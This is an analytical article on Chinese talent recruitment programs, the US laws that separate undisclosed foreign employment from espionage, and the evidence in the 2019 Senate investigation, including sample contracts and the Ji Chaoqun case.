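# Chinese talent recruitment programs and the risk of recruitment in US–China scientific exchanges

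## Job offers, undisclosed ties and espionage

China's central and local governments run talent recruitment programs, which pay scientists abroad to work for Chinese institutions full-time or for part of the year. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. China's intelligence services, including the Ministry of State Security (MSS), look for people who can pass them protected information. American officials have often treated the two activities as a single threat, and from November 2018 to February 2022 the Justice Department pursued both kinds of case under the China Initiative. A person who holds a Chinese professorship can also steal information, but hiring a scientist and recruiting a spy are different acts under different laws, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of the other.

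A university in China might invite a materials scientist at an American university, whose laboratory runs on a federal grant, to give a lecture and offer to pay for her flight. She might give the talk and fly home. She might accept a job there, with the full knowledge of her own university and the agency that funds her. She might take a part-time post in China, keep her American one, and leave the Chinese post off her grant forms. Or she might start sending her hosts designs that a company shared with her laboratory in confidence. These four cases are very different in law, but for the first few months they can look the same from outside, because each may involve only some emails, a plane ticket and a dinner.

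### What the law forbids, and what a prosecutor must prove

Giving an invited talk does not usually count as joining a talent recruitment program. *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, by the then White House science adviser, Prabhakar (2024), defines such programs so broadly that free travel or an honorary title can count as pay, but it exempts invited lectures, open conferences and scholarly publication. The exemption lapses if the host is on one of the lists of foreign institutions and programs that Congress ordered in a 2019 defense law, so a scientist has good reason to check who is paying for her trip. University offices read the rule similarly. Southern Illinois University System's *Foreign Talent Programs* advises that an invitation to present at an international conference is not necessarily recruitment.

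A declared job in China is generally lawful too, but people on federal money face limits. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, staff of federal research agencies may not join any foreign talent recruitment program, and researchers who only hold federal grants may not join a "malign" one. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets two tests for a malign program, which must meet both. First, the sponsor must be in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus any that the Secretary of State adds) or appear on one of the lists. Second, the program must provide its benefits in exchange for at least one of nine things. Some of these are alarming, such as handing over an American laboratory's nonpublic data without permission, or a duty to hide the arrangement from one's employer. Others would look merely clumsy in an ordinary employment contract, such as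 a clause that makes it very hard to quit. Any program based in China meets the first test, so whether it counts as malign depends on what it requires in return for the benefits.

A researcher can also breach a disclosure rule. Grant applicants must disclose any foreign talent program they belong to and certify every year that they belong to no malign one. The certification is currently part of a standard biographical form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies*. The two duties are easy to confuse, and Fairleigh Dickinson University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program* (2026) reminds researchers that various agencies want harmless programs disclosed too. A breach can be handled without a prosecutor. Under the same title of the U.S. Code, an agency may demand to see the contract. If the obligations in it duplicate the funded work or interfere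 with it, the agency may remove the researcher from the grant, cut the money or end the award. The agency only has to show that its allegations are more likely true than not (a preponderance of evidence).

Undisclosed ties can become a criminal matter when the scientist lies about them. *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists what the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. The statement must be false, concern a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and be material, which means capable of influencing the agency's decisions. It need not have influenced anyone, and she need not have made it directly to the agency. Willfulness is harder to prove, because the prosecutor must show that she knew the statement was untrue and knew that making it was unlawful,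 so a scientist who misread a vague form has a real defense.

Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, the government must prove a scheme to get money or property through material falsehoods, an interstate or foreign electronic communication in furtherance of it, and an intent to "deceive and cheat", not merely to deceive. In a research-integrity case, where a scientist is prosecuted for concealing a foreign job or grant rather than for taking anything, it can be unclear whether she cheated anyone. She may have hidden a job in Wuhan but done all the research her grant paid for. Of two Supreme Court rulings issued after the China Initiative ended, one favors the defense in such a case and the other favors the prosecution. *Ciminelli* (2023) confined the fraud statutes to traditional property, so depriving someone of the right to control their assets is not enough. *Kousisis*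 (2025) held that tricking a victim into a contract that costs money is fraud even if the trickster intends no net loss. The Ninth Circuit also requires the lie to concern the nature of the bargain, and whether hiding a second employer meets that test is open to dispute.

A trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The company designs in the scientist's laboratory fit this definition well, but most university research does not, because it is meant to be published. The Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* requires the prosecutor to prove that the scientist knowingly took, copied, sent or received the secret without authorization, that it relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, that she intended someone other than the owner to profit,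 and that she intended or knew that the owner would be harmed.

To prove economic espionage rather than ordinary trade secret theft, the government must show that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, or an agent or "instrumentality" of one, under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. An instrumentality includes any institution that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, which on its face would cover many Chinese universities. Prosecutors need not prove harm to the owner, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* points out, and the benefit need not be economic. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived checklist for prosecutors, *1124. Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1831*, includes proof that the information was a trade secret and that the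 defendant knew it was proprietary. In conspiracy cases, the information need not have been a trade secret if the defendant reasonably believed it was. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit heard an appeal by a man whom a New York jury had convicted of conspiring to commit economic espionage.

A person can be guilty of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, under section 951 of the federal criminal code, without passing on any information. The government must prove that the defendant agreed to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control, did something there on its behalf, and had not notified the Attorney General. The agreement has to be mutual, according to the legal publisher Justia's summary of another appeals court's ruling, *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021). The act itself can be legal. Judge St. Eve (2024), in *United States v.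 Ji Chaoqun*, noted that the law's earlier targets included the recruitment of skilled workers for Germany in the 1930s. A headhunter in Boston who takes orders from a Chinese ministry could in principle face the same charge today, though people engaged in a "legal commercial transaction" have a defense.

The most serious of the relevant laws is the Espionage Act. Its gravest provision, section 794, covers delivering national defense information to a foreign government. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant delivered such information, or tried to, with intent or reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A university scientist who does no defense work has little such information, while a weapons laboratory employee may have a great deal.

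### Talent spotting

Talent spotting means picking out people whose knowledge, access or circumstances make them worth recruiting. University recruiters do it all the time, and so do intelligence officers, for whom it is an early step in a longer process. A recruiter filling a chair in materials science and an intelligence officer would both want to know what a visiting lecturer works on, who her collaborators are, whether she is happy where she is, whether she has family in China and what it would take to bring her back next summer. A host can gather this information for both over one dinner, and may not know where it ends up.

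Talent recruitment seeks a person's work, usually under a written contract and often with a title that both sides are glad to advertise, whereas intelligence recruitment seeks protected information and has to stay hidden because its purpose is illicit. A talent contract that forbids the scientist to tell her American employer about it blurs this distinction, since it makes concealment part of an ordinary job. Even then, she is hiding a job, and it takes separate proof to show that she is also passing on someone else's secrets.

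Recruitment by an intelligence service can start somewhere as ordinary as a career fair. According to St. Eve's account of the trial evidence, an MSS officer met Ji Chaoqun at one in China in January 2013, during Ji's last year of university, and asked whether he would like to join a "confidential unit". That August Ji flew to Chicago for graduate school on a ticket the MSS had paid for. Two years later Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer who specialized in stealing aviation secrets, asked him to buy background reports on eight scientists working on aviation technologies in the United States, and then on a ninth. Ji bought the reports from commercial companies under an alias, sent them to Xu in an encrypted file labeled as midterm test questions, and received $1,000.

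Anyone could have ordered those reports. Ji stole no aircraft design, and the court mentions no talent program in its account of the facts. He did talent spotting, or the clerical part of it, at the direction of a foreign intelligence service, and section 951 covers that. The jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent, of conspiring to do so, and of lying to the US Army, whose reserves he had joined. It acquitted him of two counts of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Army Reservist Convicted of Acting Within the United States*. The appeals court mistakenly wrote that he was found guilty on all counts. He received eight years in prison.

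Most of the first eight scientists on Xu's list were born in China or Taiwan, which made them targets of the MSS. Being targeted is not evidence that any of them helped the MSS, but that distinction is easily lost once officials start to talk about collectors.

### The "non-traditional collector"

US officials use "non-traditional collector" to mean a person, such as a student or researcher, who gathers sensitive information for a foreign state without being a professional spy. John Brown, then head of counterintelligence at the FBI, used the phrase at a November 2019 Senate hearing, published as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise From China's Talent Recruitment Plans* (2021). He said such people collect what the Chinese government wants even though they are not intelligence officers. Ji fits this description.

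The problem with the phrase "non-traditional collector" is that it has no set criteria. It can be applied to someone without proof of an agreement or foreign direction, both of which prosecutors had to prove to convict Ji, or even proof that the information was protected. It could cover a scientist with a fully declared post in Wuhan who explains her published papers to her colleagues there. Brown moved directly from collectors to talent programs, which he presented as one of China's many ways of collecting information. At the same hearing, a State Department official applied the phrase to the screening of Chinese visa applicants.

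The FBI's outreach to universities raised fears of spying and profiling that the bureau says it did not intend. Senator Tom Carper told Brown that one university president had publicly described the outreach as an inappropriate direction to spy on foreign-born students. Senator Mitt Romney said that people in Utah, after an FBI briefing, feared that anything they did about the threat would look like profiling. Michael Lauer of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, said that violators were a small proportion of scientists and that he worried about the morale of honest foreign-born researchers. Brown answered Carper that the FBI had no intention of spying on students and saw its relationship with universities as a partnership. Brown had already said in opening testimony that ethnicity plays no role in FBI investigations, that the bureau investigates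 specific people on specific evidence, and that it had never asked a university to profile anyone. That may well describe how agents open cases, but it does not help a dean who has no specific evidence about anyone and has just heard that the threat consists of people who are not spies.

### The FBI's concern

Brown's argument is reasonable and does not depend on the phrase. China offers money and laboratories to people abroad who have access to research it wants. Brown testified that many of the contracts describe work that mirrors what the scientist already does in the United States, and that they protect China's rights to the resulting patents. Scientists on those terms have a continuing incentive to take results to China, even if no intelligence officer directs them. Brown also said that "mere participation in a talent plan is not illegal", and that participation had led to economic espionage,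 trade secret theft or grant fraud "in some cases".

The testimony gives little detail on the number of cases. Brown said yes when asked whether people associated with talent programs made up a significant percentage of the FBI's economic espionage cases. That percentage is a share of open cases, not of convictions, and it can differ enormously from the percentage of program members who are suspects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 50 espionage suspects belonged to programs with 7,000 members in all. Members would make up 60% of the suspects, but fewer than one member in 200 would be a suspect. Romney supposed that thousands of people in the country were intent on stealing technology and guessed that prosecutions were in single digits. Brown had no exact figures for either but agreed that the number of prosecutions was not large.

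A gap that wide could mean that the FBI was catching few of the thieves, that there were far fewer thieves than Romney supposed, or that much of the conduct that worried officials was not a crime. Testimony cannot settle which explanation is right, but contracts, grant reviews, court records, surveys and proven spy cases can each answer part of the question, provided one checks whether each kind of evidence documents job offers, undisclosed ties or espionage, and how often.

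## What Chinese program documents and contracts show

For most of the 1980s and 1990s, Chinese officials wanted students to return from abroad. Many of the most successful stayed away, and in 2001 several ministries issued a joint policy that asked them to help China from wherever they lived. They could hold a part-time post in China, do joint or commissioned research, start a company or train people. The slogan changed from "return and serve the country" to "serve the country".

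In the 2016 call for applications to the Thousand Talents Plan, *2016年国家“千人计划”申报工作的通知*, officials encouraged employers to use talented people without having to own them, keep them on site or hire them in any set form. They said that neither location nor skin color should matter. Such arrangements let an expert work for more than one employer, and much of the trouble in the United States has come from universities that did not know their researchers also worked for Chinese employers.

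### How the Thousand Talents Plan chose its recruits

The central government launched the plan in 2008 to bring in about 2,000 leading experts within five to ten years, mostly in high technology. By 2017 it had recruited more than 7,000 people, according to the 2019 Senate report on the programs. The figures are not quite comparable, because officials had added new tracks, including one for much younger scientists. The 2017 total also combines people who moved to China for good with people who kept a job abroad, so it is a poor guide to how many American laboratories employed a member.

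The Thousand Talents Plan placed recruits through four "platforms", or kinds of employer and project: major national research projects, leading university departments and laboratories, big state companies and banks, and high-technology business parks. A physicist and a risk manager at a state bank could both be recruits. In the 2016 call, officials also sought specialists in diplomacy, psychology and intellectual property law.

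The time a recruit had to spend in China depended on the track. Under the 2016 terms, the long-term track required at least three years of full-time work in China. The short-term track required two months a year for three years and was open to foreigners with no Chinese ancestry. Foreign experts not of Chinese descent also had a separate track. A startup track took founders who had returned within the previous six years and whose companies were two to five years old. The youth track, which dates from about 2011, took scientists generally under 40 who would come full-time. American concerns about double employment mostly involve the short-term track, because its recruits usually have another job for the rest of the year.

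A Chinese employer normally put the scientist forward. The clearest account of the procedure is *Detailed Rules for the “Thousand Talents Program” High-Level Foreign Expert Project* (2020), a translation of Chinese rules from 2011 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers the track for foreign experts. The employer approached a candidate, reached a preliminary understanding and filed a report with its provincial or ministerial foreign-expert office. The State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs, the lead agency for this track, then had experts evaluate the candidate. It sent its recommendations to a Special Projects Office, which ran a second expert review and reported to an interagency Working Group for approval. The employer signed the work contract only after that approval.

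Sample contracts also show the first of these steps from the candidate's side. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, has published several contracts labeled MFTRP, for malign foreign talent recruitment program. NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 3*, from 2013, is a "tentative" employment contract. The university promised to recommend the scientist to a program, and the scientist promised not to sign a similar agreement with anyone else. The job would start within six months of the scientist's admission to the program. A scientist could therefore sign a contract well before becoming a member, which makes it harder to establish when they joined.

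The Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages the careers of senior officials, oversaw the whole process. It issued the 2011 rules and housed the Special Projects Office. According to the Senate report, which relies on an FBI document, the department made the final decision, but the rules for foreign experts assign that decision to the Working Group. Since the department led that group, the difference probably mattered little to candidates.

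The Party controls selection, as it does senior appointments at Chinese universities and state banks, so its role here need not be sinister. The 2011 rules give the intelligence services no role, but this is weak evidence that they had none, since officials would be unlikely to publish one. Still, every step in the rules makes sense as a way to hire and pay people.

A foreign expert on a long-term contract received 1 million yuan from the central government (about $143,000 at the exchange rate CSET used), and the employer added 3 to 5 million yuan in research funding. Officials planned to recruit 50 to 100 such experts a year. If an expert broke the contract, the employer could ask to end it and recover part of the money.

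Chinese officials use the label "foreign expert" for work permits as well as talent programs, so a foreign expert's permit alone does not make someone a member of a talent program. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Overseas Talent Recruitment* (2023) includes a 2016 notice on permits that counts accomplished people in advertising, sports and music as experts.

### What the contracts require

Employers rarely publish their professors' contracts, so the public ones come mostly from American agencies. The University of California Office of the President's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* lists eight contracts that the National Science Foundation put online as examples of malign programs. Another, the *Thousand Talents Program Appointment Agreement*, comes from the National Institutes of Health's case studies. The agencies chose these contracts to illustrate a problem, so they show that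 certain terms exist but not how common those terms are. A scientist who moved to China permanently and gave up her American grants would be unlikely to appear in the agencies' files, as would one whose part-time post raised no concerns.

NSF also blacked out the country's name in its examples, leaving only the label "CoC", for "country of concern". The 2013 contract is almost certainly Chinese, because its goals for the scientist match those in the NIH agreement nearly sentence for sentence, and the NIH agreement mentions the Chinese Communist Party. Both seem to come from the same template.

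The terms vary widely. NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 2* provides high pay for up to nine months' work a year. NSF's *Explanation of Outside Activity* contains a much less demanding consulting contract and a memo in which the American professor describes the job. The table compares these two contracts with the 2013 contract and the NIH agreement, whose signatory was to help with cancer research.

| Contract | Working time per year | Pay | Rights and credit | Leaving early |
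|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month contract (NSF) | Up to nine months, partly from elsewhere | $50,000 a month | Results belong to the job; host named first | Host must get permission from above |
| 2013 full-time contract (NSF) | At least nine months | Set by program and university | Works for hire; host named first | Consent, higher approval, possible liability |
| Cancer researcher's agreement (NIH) | One to three months | Up to 105,000 yuan a year, plus 275,000 yuan in bonuses | No patent clause in the unredacted text | Consent, Party review, possible liability |
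| Consultant's contract (NSF) | Up to about 60 days, by the professor's account | Monthly fee, redacted | Host named with other employers; US duties acknowledged | Mutual consent |

**Pay.** The cancer researcher could earn at most 590,000 yuan (roughly $84,000) over three years, while the scientist on the nine-month contract could earn $450,000 in a single year. Prosecutors alleged that Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was offered pay close to the latter. According to the *Charles Lieber Criminal Complaint* (2020), his contract with Wuhan University of Technology provided for up to $50,000 a month and about $150,000 a year in expenses, and he was also awarded more than $1.5 million. Generous pay doesn't break any American rule by itself, but it gives a scientist more to lose by telling an employer who might object.

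The nine-month contract is hard to reconcile with a full-time American job, since an American academic year also lasts about nine months. The host makes this slightly easier by counting some work done elsewhere, including patent applications and papers in the host's name. But this worsens the conflict in another way, because a professor could write a paper in her American office, on a federal grant, and count it toward her hours in China. The consultant, by contrast, planned to travel during breaks and long weekends. In NSF's *MFTRP Example Contract 6*, a renewal for up to two months a year, the parties agreed that the scientist would work outside normal hours or as the rules on paid outside activities allowed. The host would also pay for Skype meetings.

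Chinese programs offer recruits laboratory space, equipment and startup money, as any university does for a professor it wants. Under the nine-month contract, though, the host manages the research money, and the scientist may spend it after discussion with a local "co-professor". The South China Morning Post's *China's programme for recruiting foreign scientists comes under scrutiny* describes a dispute over this kind of arrangement. A Thousand Talents recruit named Leonhardt, who left after one summer in Guangzhou, alleged that his hosts had mistranslated agreements and bought equipment covertly. Sailing He, of the host center, denied that it had diverted any funds, and others there said that Leonhardt had agreed to let them administer most of the grant. Sailing He also pointed out that Leonhardt was getting $20,000 a month and said, "He doesn't need to care about the details."

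The nine-month contract also requires the scientist to apply for and carry out at least one major national or international project. Universities commonly expect new professors to win grants, but one of the nine terms that can make a program malign under American law is a requirement to win funding from the sponsoring government with the foreign institution as recipient. An ordinary hiring target can therefore disqualify a federally funded researcher if the employer is in China. The consultant's team only had to "seek" such projects, a weaker obligation that less clearly meets that term.

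**Patents and credit.** The nine-month contract calls for the scientist to publish 10 to 15 papers and file three to five patents. The host's name comes first on publications, and the results count as the product of the job. The 2013 contract makes the results works for hire. These clauses are unremarkable for someone who has really moved to China, but when a scientist also works for an American university, both employers can claim the same invention. American universities usually own what their professors invent, and they must report inventions made with federal money. A scientist who gives the Chinese host something that belongs to her American university has a serious legal problem.

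An annex to the consultant's contract acknowledges that the professor already has to disclose inventions and assign certain rights elsewhere, and the host asks for credit only alongside his other affiliations. Contracts can protect China's claim to patents, as the FBI's John Brown testified, but a Chinese employer and an American professor could also write one that respected the American claim. The unredacted text of these contracts includes no request for data, samples or secrets from an American laboratory, though the patent targets could tempt a scientist to bring them anyway.

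The four contracts in the table contain no visible instruction to hide the job from an American employer, and the consultant wrote a memo to explain the job. Nondisclosure terms in other contracts, described in the 2019 Senate report, directly conflict with grant rules. A university can reasonably ask a visiting professor to keep its unpublished research confidential, but not to hide the professorship from an agency that requires her to declare it. Both kinds of clause might appear under the heading "confidentiality", so a reader has to check the text to tell which kind a contract contains.

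**Recruiting others.** The scientist on the nine-month contract must build a team, bring in "high level talents", organize one or two international conferences and invite two or three top international scientists to visit or lecture. The consultant had to recruit members for a four-person research center. Under the renewal, the host helped the scientist find students, which is ordinary academic practice. American law restricts requirements to recruit researchers into the talent program itself. Hiring a postdoc for one's own laboratory falls outside that restriction, but recruiting a colleague into the program may fall under it.

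A host with an invitation quota may invite a visiting lecturer because he admires her work, because he needs to meet the quota, or both.

Even the modest contracts restrict leaving. The cancer researcher had to help young colleagues only "if time permits", but to resign he needed a special reason, three months' notice, the university's consent and a review by the city Party's Organization Department. He could also be liable for breach of contract. The consultant's contract provides for cancellation by consensus. American law treats a program as potentially malign if a member cannot leave except in extraordinary circumstances, and whether a consent clause goes that far is open to argument. In practice, a scientist who lives in the United States can stop turning up, as Leonhardt did after his summer in Guangzhou. The clause would then matter mainly for its financial consequences and for how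 an American agency interprets it.

NSF's reasons for choosing the consultant's contract as an example of a malign one are not obvious. The most likely are the exit clause and the duties to recruit a team and seek the host country's research money. If the contract does qualify as malign, the professor's careful memo would not protect him today, because disclosing participation in a malign program does not make it permissible.

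### After the name disappeared

In October 2018, Chinese institutions began deleting public references to the Thousand Talents Plan, according to the Senate report. Under a notice circulated that autumn, employers were to keep the plan's name out of written interview invitations. This was concealment, but the FBI was by then investigating members, so officials who believed their recruits had done nothing wrong would also have had a reason to stop advertising them. The deletions made it harder to check membership from public lists, but they do not show what the members had been doing.

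The Thousand Talents program continued after its publicity stopped. *“高端外国专家引进计划”申报说明*, a set of slides for applicants, describes rules of October 12, 2018 that created a foreign-expert department within China's science ministry. The department's duties included guiding the Thousand Talents project for foreign experts. That same month, institutions were removing the program's name from websites.

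In January 2019 the ministry invited applications to a reorganized program, the High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Plan. As before, employers had to apply on behalf of the foreigners they wanted. CSET's tracker of Chinese talent programs lists it as established in 2019 and active. The program is fairly easy to study because officials kept publishing instructions for it.

Qiming attracts the most attention abroad, but much less about it is public. In August 2023 Reuters reported that Qiming, which the industry ministry oversaw, had replaced the Thousand Talents Plan and recruited in sensitive fields such as semiconductors. Its sources were government documents and people familiar with the recruitment, who described typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. Reuters also found that officials did not announce who had been selected.

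Some evidence for Qiming comes from outside the press. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Strategies for Nurturing and Supporting STI Talents in China* (2025) describes an "Enlightenment Plan", almost certainly a literal translation of Qiming, as a sequel to the Thousand Talents Plan with several types of recruit. Because a Japanese government agency treats the program as real, its existence is hard to doubt. The details that matter most for judging risk are much less certain. Accounts of bonuses and recruiting methods rest largely on press reporting, and there is no reliable public count of recruits or public set of Qiming contracts to compare with the older ones. It is reasonable to assume that Qiming's terms match those of the Thousand Talents Plan, but this is still a guess.

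China's natural science foundation, the country's main government funder of basic research, took over some of the work of attracting younger scientists. Since 2021 it has run an overseas version of its fund for excellent young scientists, with open calls for applications. Winners must give up their foreign jobs and work full-time in China for at least three years, which removes the problem of having two employers at once. A scientist who leaves an American university for such a grant is changing jobs, as academics do every year, though the university may regret the loss.

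Provinces and cities run their own schemes, often with their own money. The Japan Science and Technology Agency judges local support to be as substantial as the central government's. The cancer researcher's agreement, which appears to belong to a city's version of the Thousand Talents program, combines a bonus from that program, an additional 25,000 yuan from the district and a living allowance funded by both the university and the host institute. "Thousand Talents" on a CV may therefore mean a city award, which the national total of 7,000 may not include. The Japanese agency also found that titles have become so closely tied to pay that many researchers in China network to obtain them and move from job to job for a higher salary. Some people also seek the titles for prestige.

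Press reports describe a further plan in Beijing, still unconfirmed, for a new program aimed at 1,000 scientists in fields that include AI. There is firmer evidence that China wants foreign AI experts under its existing programs. The official 2025 application guide, *2025年度国家外国专家项目申报指南* (2025), lists AI first among four priority fields for top foreign experts, ahead of biomedicine, integrated circuits and quantum technology. An expert should work in China for at least two months over the life of the project, which comes with 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in funding. Professors at well-known foreign universities and senior technical staff at well-known foreign companies qualify, so an engineer at an American AI company could already be a candidate.

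Chinese officials say openly that they want technology. In the 2011 rules, they described recruiting foreigners as a contribution to China's modernization, and in the 2025 guide they sought people who could work on "key core technologies" and urgent national needs. State media have described the aim as an innovation-driven economy and the free movement of talent, with respect for intellectual property. The published rules and most contract terms fit that account reasonably well. They also fit Brown's view, because a government can pursue a technology by hiring the people who understand it.

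Some of that research has military uses. CSET's translations include a 2019 guide to talent programs at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research organization, whose priorities included defense-related technologies under the policy of "military-civil fusion". A scientist who takes such a job openly and brings only her own skill has stolen nothing, but she may still help China's armed forces. A search for spies would not find her, though the United States can try to prevent such help with export controls or limits on who receives federal money.

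## The 2019 Senate investigation and the research agencies' inquiries

On November 18, 2019, Rob Portman, the Republican chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and Tom Carper, its senior Democrat, published a staff report on China's talent programs. They claimed that American taxpayers had unwittingly paid for the rise of China's economy and military over two decades. Congress and two administrations wrote most of today's rules on talent programs within five years of the report, so the quality of its evidence matters.

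Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations worked on the report for eight months, according to the accompanying press release, *Carper, Portman Bipartisan Report Reveals Lack of Federal Response to China's Talent* (2019). They examined how the FBI, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Energy, State and Commerce departments, and the White House science office had responded to the programs. The staff were mainly investigating American agencies, which also supplied much of the evidence. The Energy Department, for instance, gave them examples of programs that had recruited its laboratory employees. Senator Rob Portman said a lot of the remaining work relied on public information, much of which Chinese institutions had since taken offline.

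Both parties supported the findings, which makes partisan exaggeration less likely. But Portman and Carper withheld the scientists' names, so outsiders cannot easily check the examples against other records.

### What the staff found at the agencies

The report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized the FBI for responding slowly to the Thousand Talents Plan. FBI headquarters did not take charge of the response until mid-2018, a decade after the plan's launch. Before that, the bureau's New Haven office had led the work. The FBI also took nearly two years to coordinate the release of information about possible program members to grant-making agencies. At the subcommittee's hearing the day after the report came out, John Brown of the FBI said that the scale of the problem had become clear in 2015 and that the bureau should have moved faster.

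The delay left the grant agencies with little information. Rebecca Keiser of NSF testified that her agency learned of the threat only in 2018. Even when the FBI provided a name, an agency had to find out whether the person belonged to a program, whether they had disclosed their membership, and whether they had done anything wrong.

The Senate staff found that NSF had no employees dedicated to grant oversight. In July 2019 NSF had barred its own personnel from talent programs, but the ban did not cover the more than 40,000 researchers it funds. Keiser explained that NSF could forbid its staff to take a second employer because it employed them. A professor on an NSF grant works for a university, so NSF had to go through the universities. Several universities had told NSF in the preceding weeks that they had disciplined researchers and wanted to move grants away from those researchers.

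NIH began looking for links to the Thousand Talents Plan among its grantees in 2018. Senate staff pointed out that NIH's visits to check on grant compliance had fallen from 28 in 2012 to three in 2018. Senator Josh Hawley asked Michael Lauer, who ran NIH's outside research funding, how he could be confident that violators were a small proportion of scientists when NIH did so little checking. Lauer conceded that NIH did not know the extent of the problem. By then it was looking at more than 140 scientists.

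The Energy Department funds more research in the physical sciences than any other federal agency, most of it at the national laboratories. Thousand Talents members had worked on sensitive research there, and some had held security clearances.

The State Department screens visa applicants who might acquire sensitive technology, and it had refused fewer than 5% of the applications it reviewed on those grounds. Some universities told the staff they relied on this screening to catch intellectual property thieves. Edward Ramotowski, a State Department official, said the law let consular officers refuse a visa for this reason only if the technology was under export control. He added that recruitment into a talent program can happen years after the visa interview, in which case questioning at the consulate would not reveal it.

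The agencies also asked grant applicants for different information on different forms. This annoyed honest researchers and made it harder to notice when someone gave two agencies conflicting information. Chris Fall, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, said that such discrepancies were often the first suggestion of impropriety.

### The strongest examples

In the most serious example in the report, a Thousand Talents member at a national laboratory downloaded more than 30,000 files without authorization just before returning to China. This is theft in the ordinary sense, and the timing makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Still, someone who copies a whole work folder can easily reach 30,000 files. At the hearing, Portman did not say what the files contained, whether any were secret, or whether anyone in China had asked for them, so the example does not establish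 economic espionage.

Another member used intellectual property created at a national laboratory to file for a US patent in the name of a Chinese company. Portman called this "effectively stealing", which seems fair on the facts he gave. The US patent office normally publishes applications, so the main loss was ownership of the invention and any income from it, rather than a secret.

Portman's claim about the members with security clearances concerned only their membership in the programs and their access to secrets. Such access makes a second employer in China a legitimate worry, but he did not allege that these members had given any secrets away, or say whether they had told the government about their Chinese posts.

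Fall testified that talent programs had recruited some laboratory employees who now had ties to foreign military research. He also knew of offers of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars to people American agencies were supporting. A scientist who moves can help a foreign military even if they take nothing but their experience. Fall's testimony is evidence of successful recruitment into military work, but not of theft.

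NIH's cases were more mixed. Some scientists had failed to disclose foreign money or jobs on their grant applications. The staff also reported theft of "intellectual capital and property", which could mean either a stolen compound or a borrowed idea. Some reviewers had shared confidential grant applications, which is much closer to theft than nondisclosure is. An application describes experiments that the applicant has not yet done, so a reviewer who shares it gives a rival laboratory the chance to do them first. In 2018 NIH asked more than 26,000 scientists to review over 80,000 applications.

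The staff also described "shadow labs", undisclosed laboratories in China where scientists did nearly the same research as in their American laboratories. Lauer said many universities learned of these laboratories only when the government asked about them. In his view, a shadow lab lets China learn results before the rest of the world and avoid repeating the American laboratory's mistakes. Most of this research was going to appear in journals anyway, so China gained time. A scientist who hid such a laboratory broke a disclosure rule, but whether she also stole anything depends on what she took there and who owned it.

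Officials acknowledged fairly openly that much of this conduct was legal. Keiser told Portman that "often a lot of these things are not in the area of being illegal", although she considered them unethical. The staff also distinguished between illegal and "extralegal" transfers of research in their recommendations.

### How the staff chose the cases

The examples have the same limitation as the agencies' sample contracts, because the agencies learned of these scientists only when something had gone wrong or seemed to have. The examples are good evidence that serious abuses happened, but they don't show how common those abuses were.

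The Senate staff could not work out how common violations were because they did not know how many program members worked in the United States or how many of those had followed the rules. Their total of 7,000 recruits was a worldwide figure and gave neither number. They also focused on one program out of more than 200.

The staff also had trouble getting contracts. Portman complained that the agencies had released too few, apparently because the FBI had discouraged them, but he chose not to issue a subpoena because he had enough "to get a flavor for it". A limited sample is weak evidence about whether everyone who signed a contract was dishonest, yet at the hearing Lauer and Fall agreed with Portman that anyone who signed one like the example on display was by definition breaking the rules of science. That contract barred the scientist from disclosing it to "unrelated parties" without consent.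 Lauer read this as covering NIH, though a scientist could argue that her main funder was a related party.

Carper asked all five witnesses how much the United States had lost to China, or at least how one might measure it. None gave a figure. Ramotowski deferred to the others, and Brown doubted that an estimate was possible but was sure the loss was significant. Fall suggested looking at the growth in Chinese patents, but admitted that only some drew on appropriated research. Keiser suggested counting Chinese publications that repeated American-funded work. This is a better idea, but scientists in different countries often pursue the same question without copying each other. China had also greatly increased its research spending over the previous decade, as Keiser said, which would have produced more patents and papers even without any theft.

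The evidence therefore falls well short of supporting the claim that American taxpayers funded China's rise. Speakers at the hearing also said little about the benefits to the United States. Hawley cited a letter in which the director of the White House science office acknowledged that American research institutions had historically gained from foreign talent programs, but he argued that the programs had since become a liability.

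The staff's recommendation on funding was milder than their rhetoric. They said that agencies should withhold grants from program members who had not fully disclosed the terms of their membership, but they did not call for a ban on all members. They also wanted agencies to declassify more information so that universities could judge the size of the problem, and Congress to reaffirm the importance of foreign students and researchers.

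### The JASON report

A month later, JASON reached a calmer conclusion from some of the same evidence. JASON is an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, often on secret matters. NSF had asked it whether openness in basic research had become a security risk. Keiser and Lauer briefed the group, as did other university and government officials, including some from the intelligence agencies. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) agrees with the Senate report that the problem was real. The group had seen classified and public evidence of Chinese conduct that conflicted with American research ethics, such as undisclosed commitments and one-sided collaborations.

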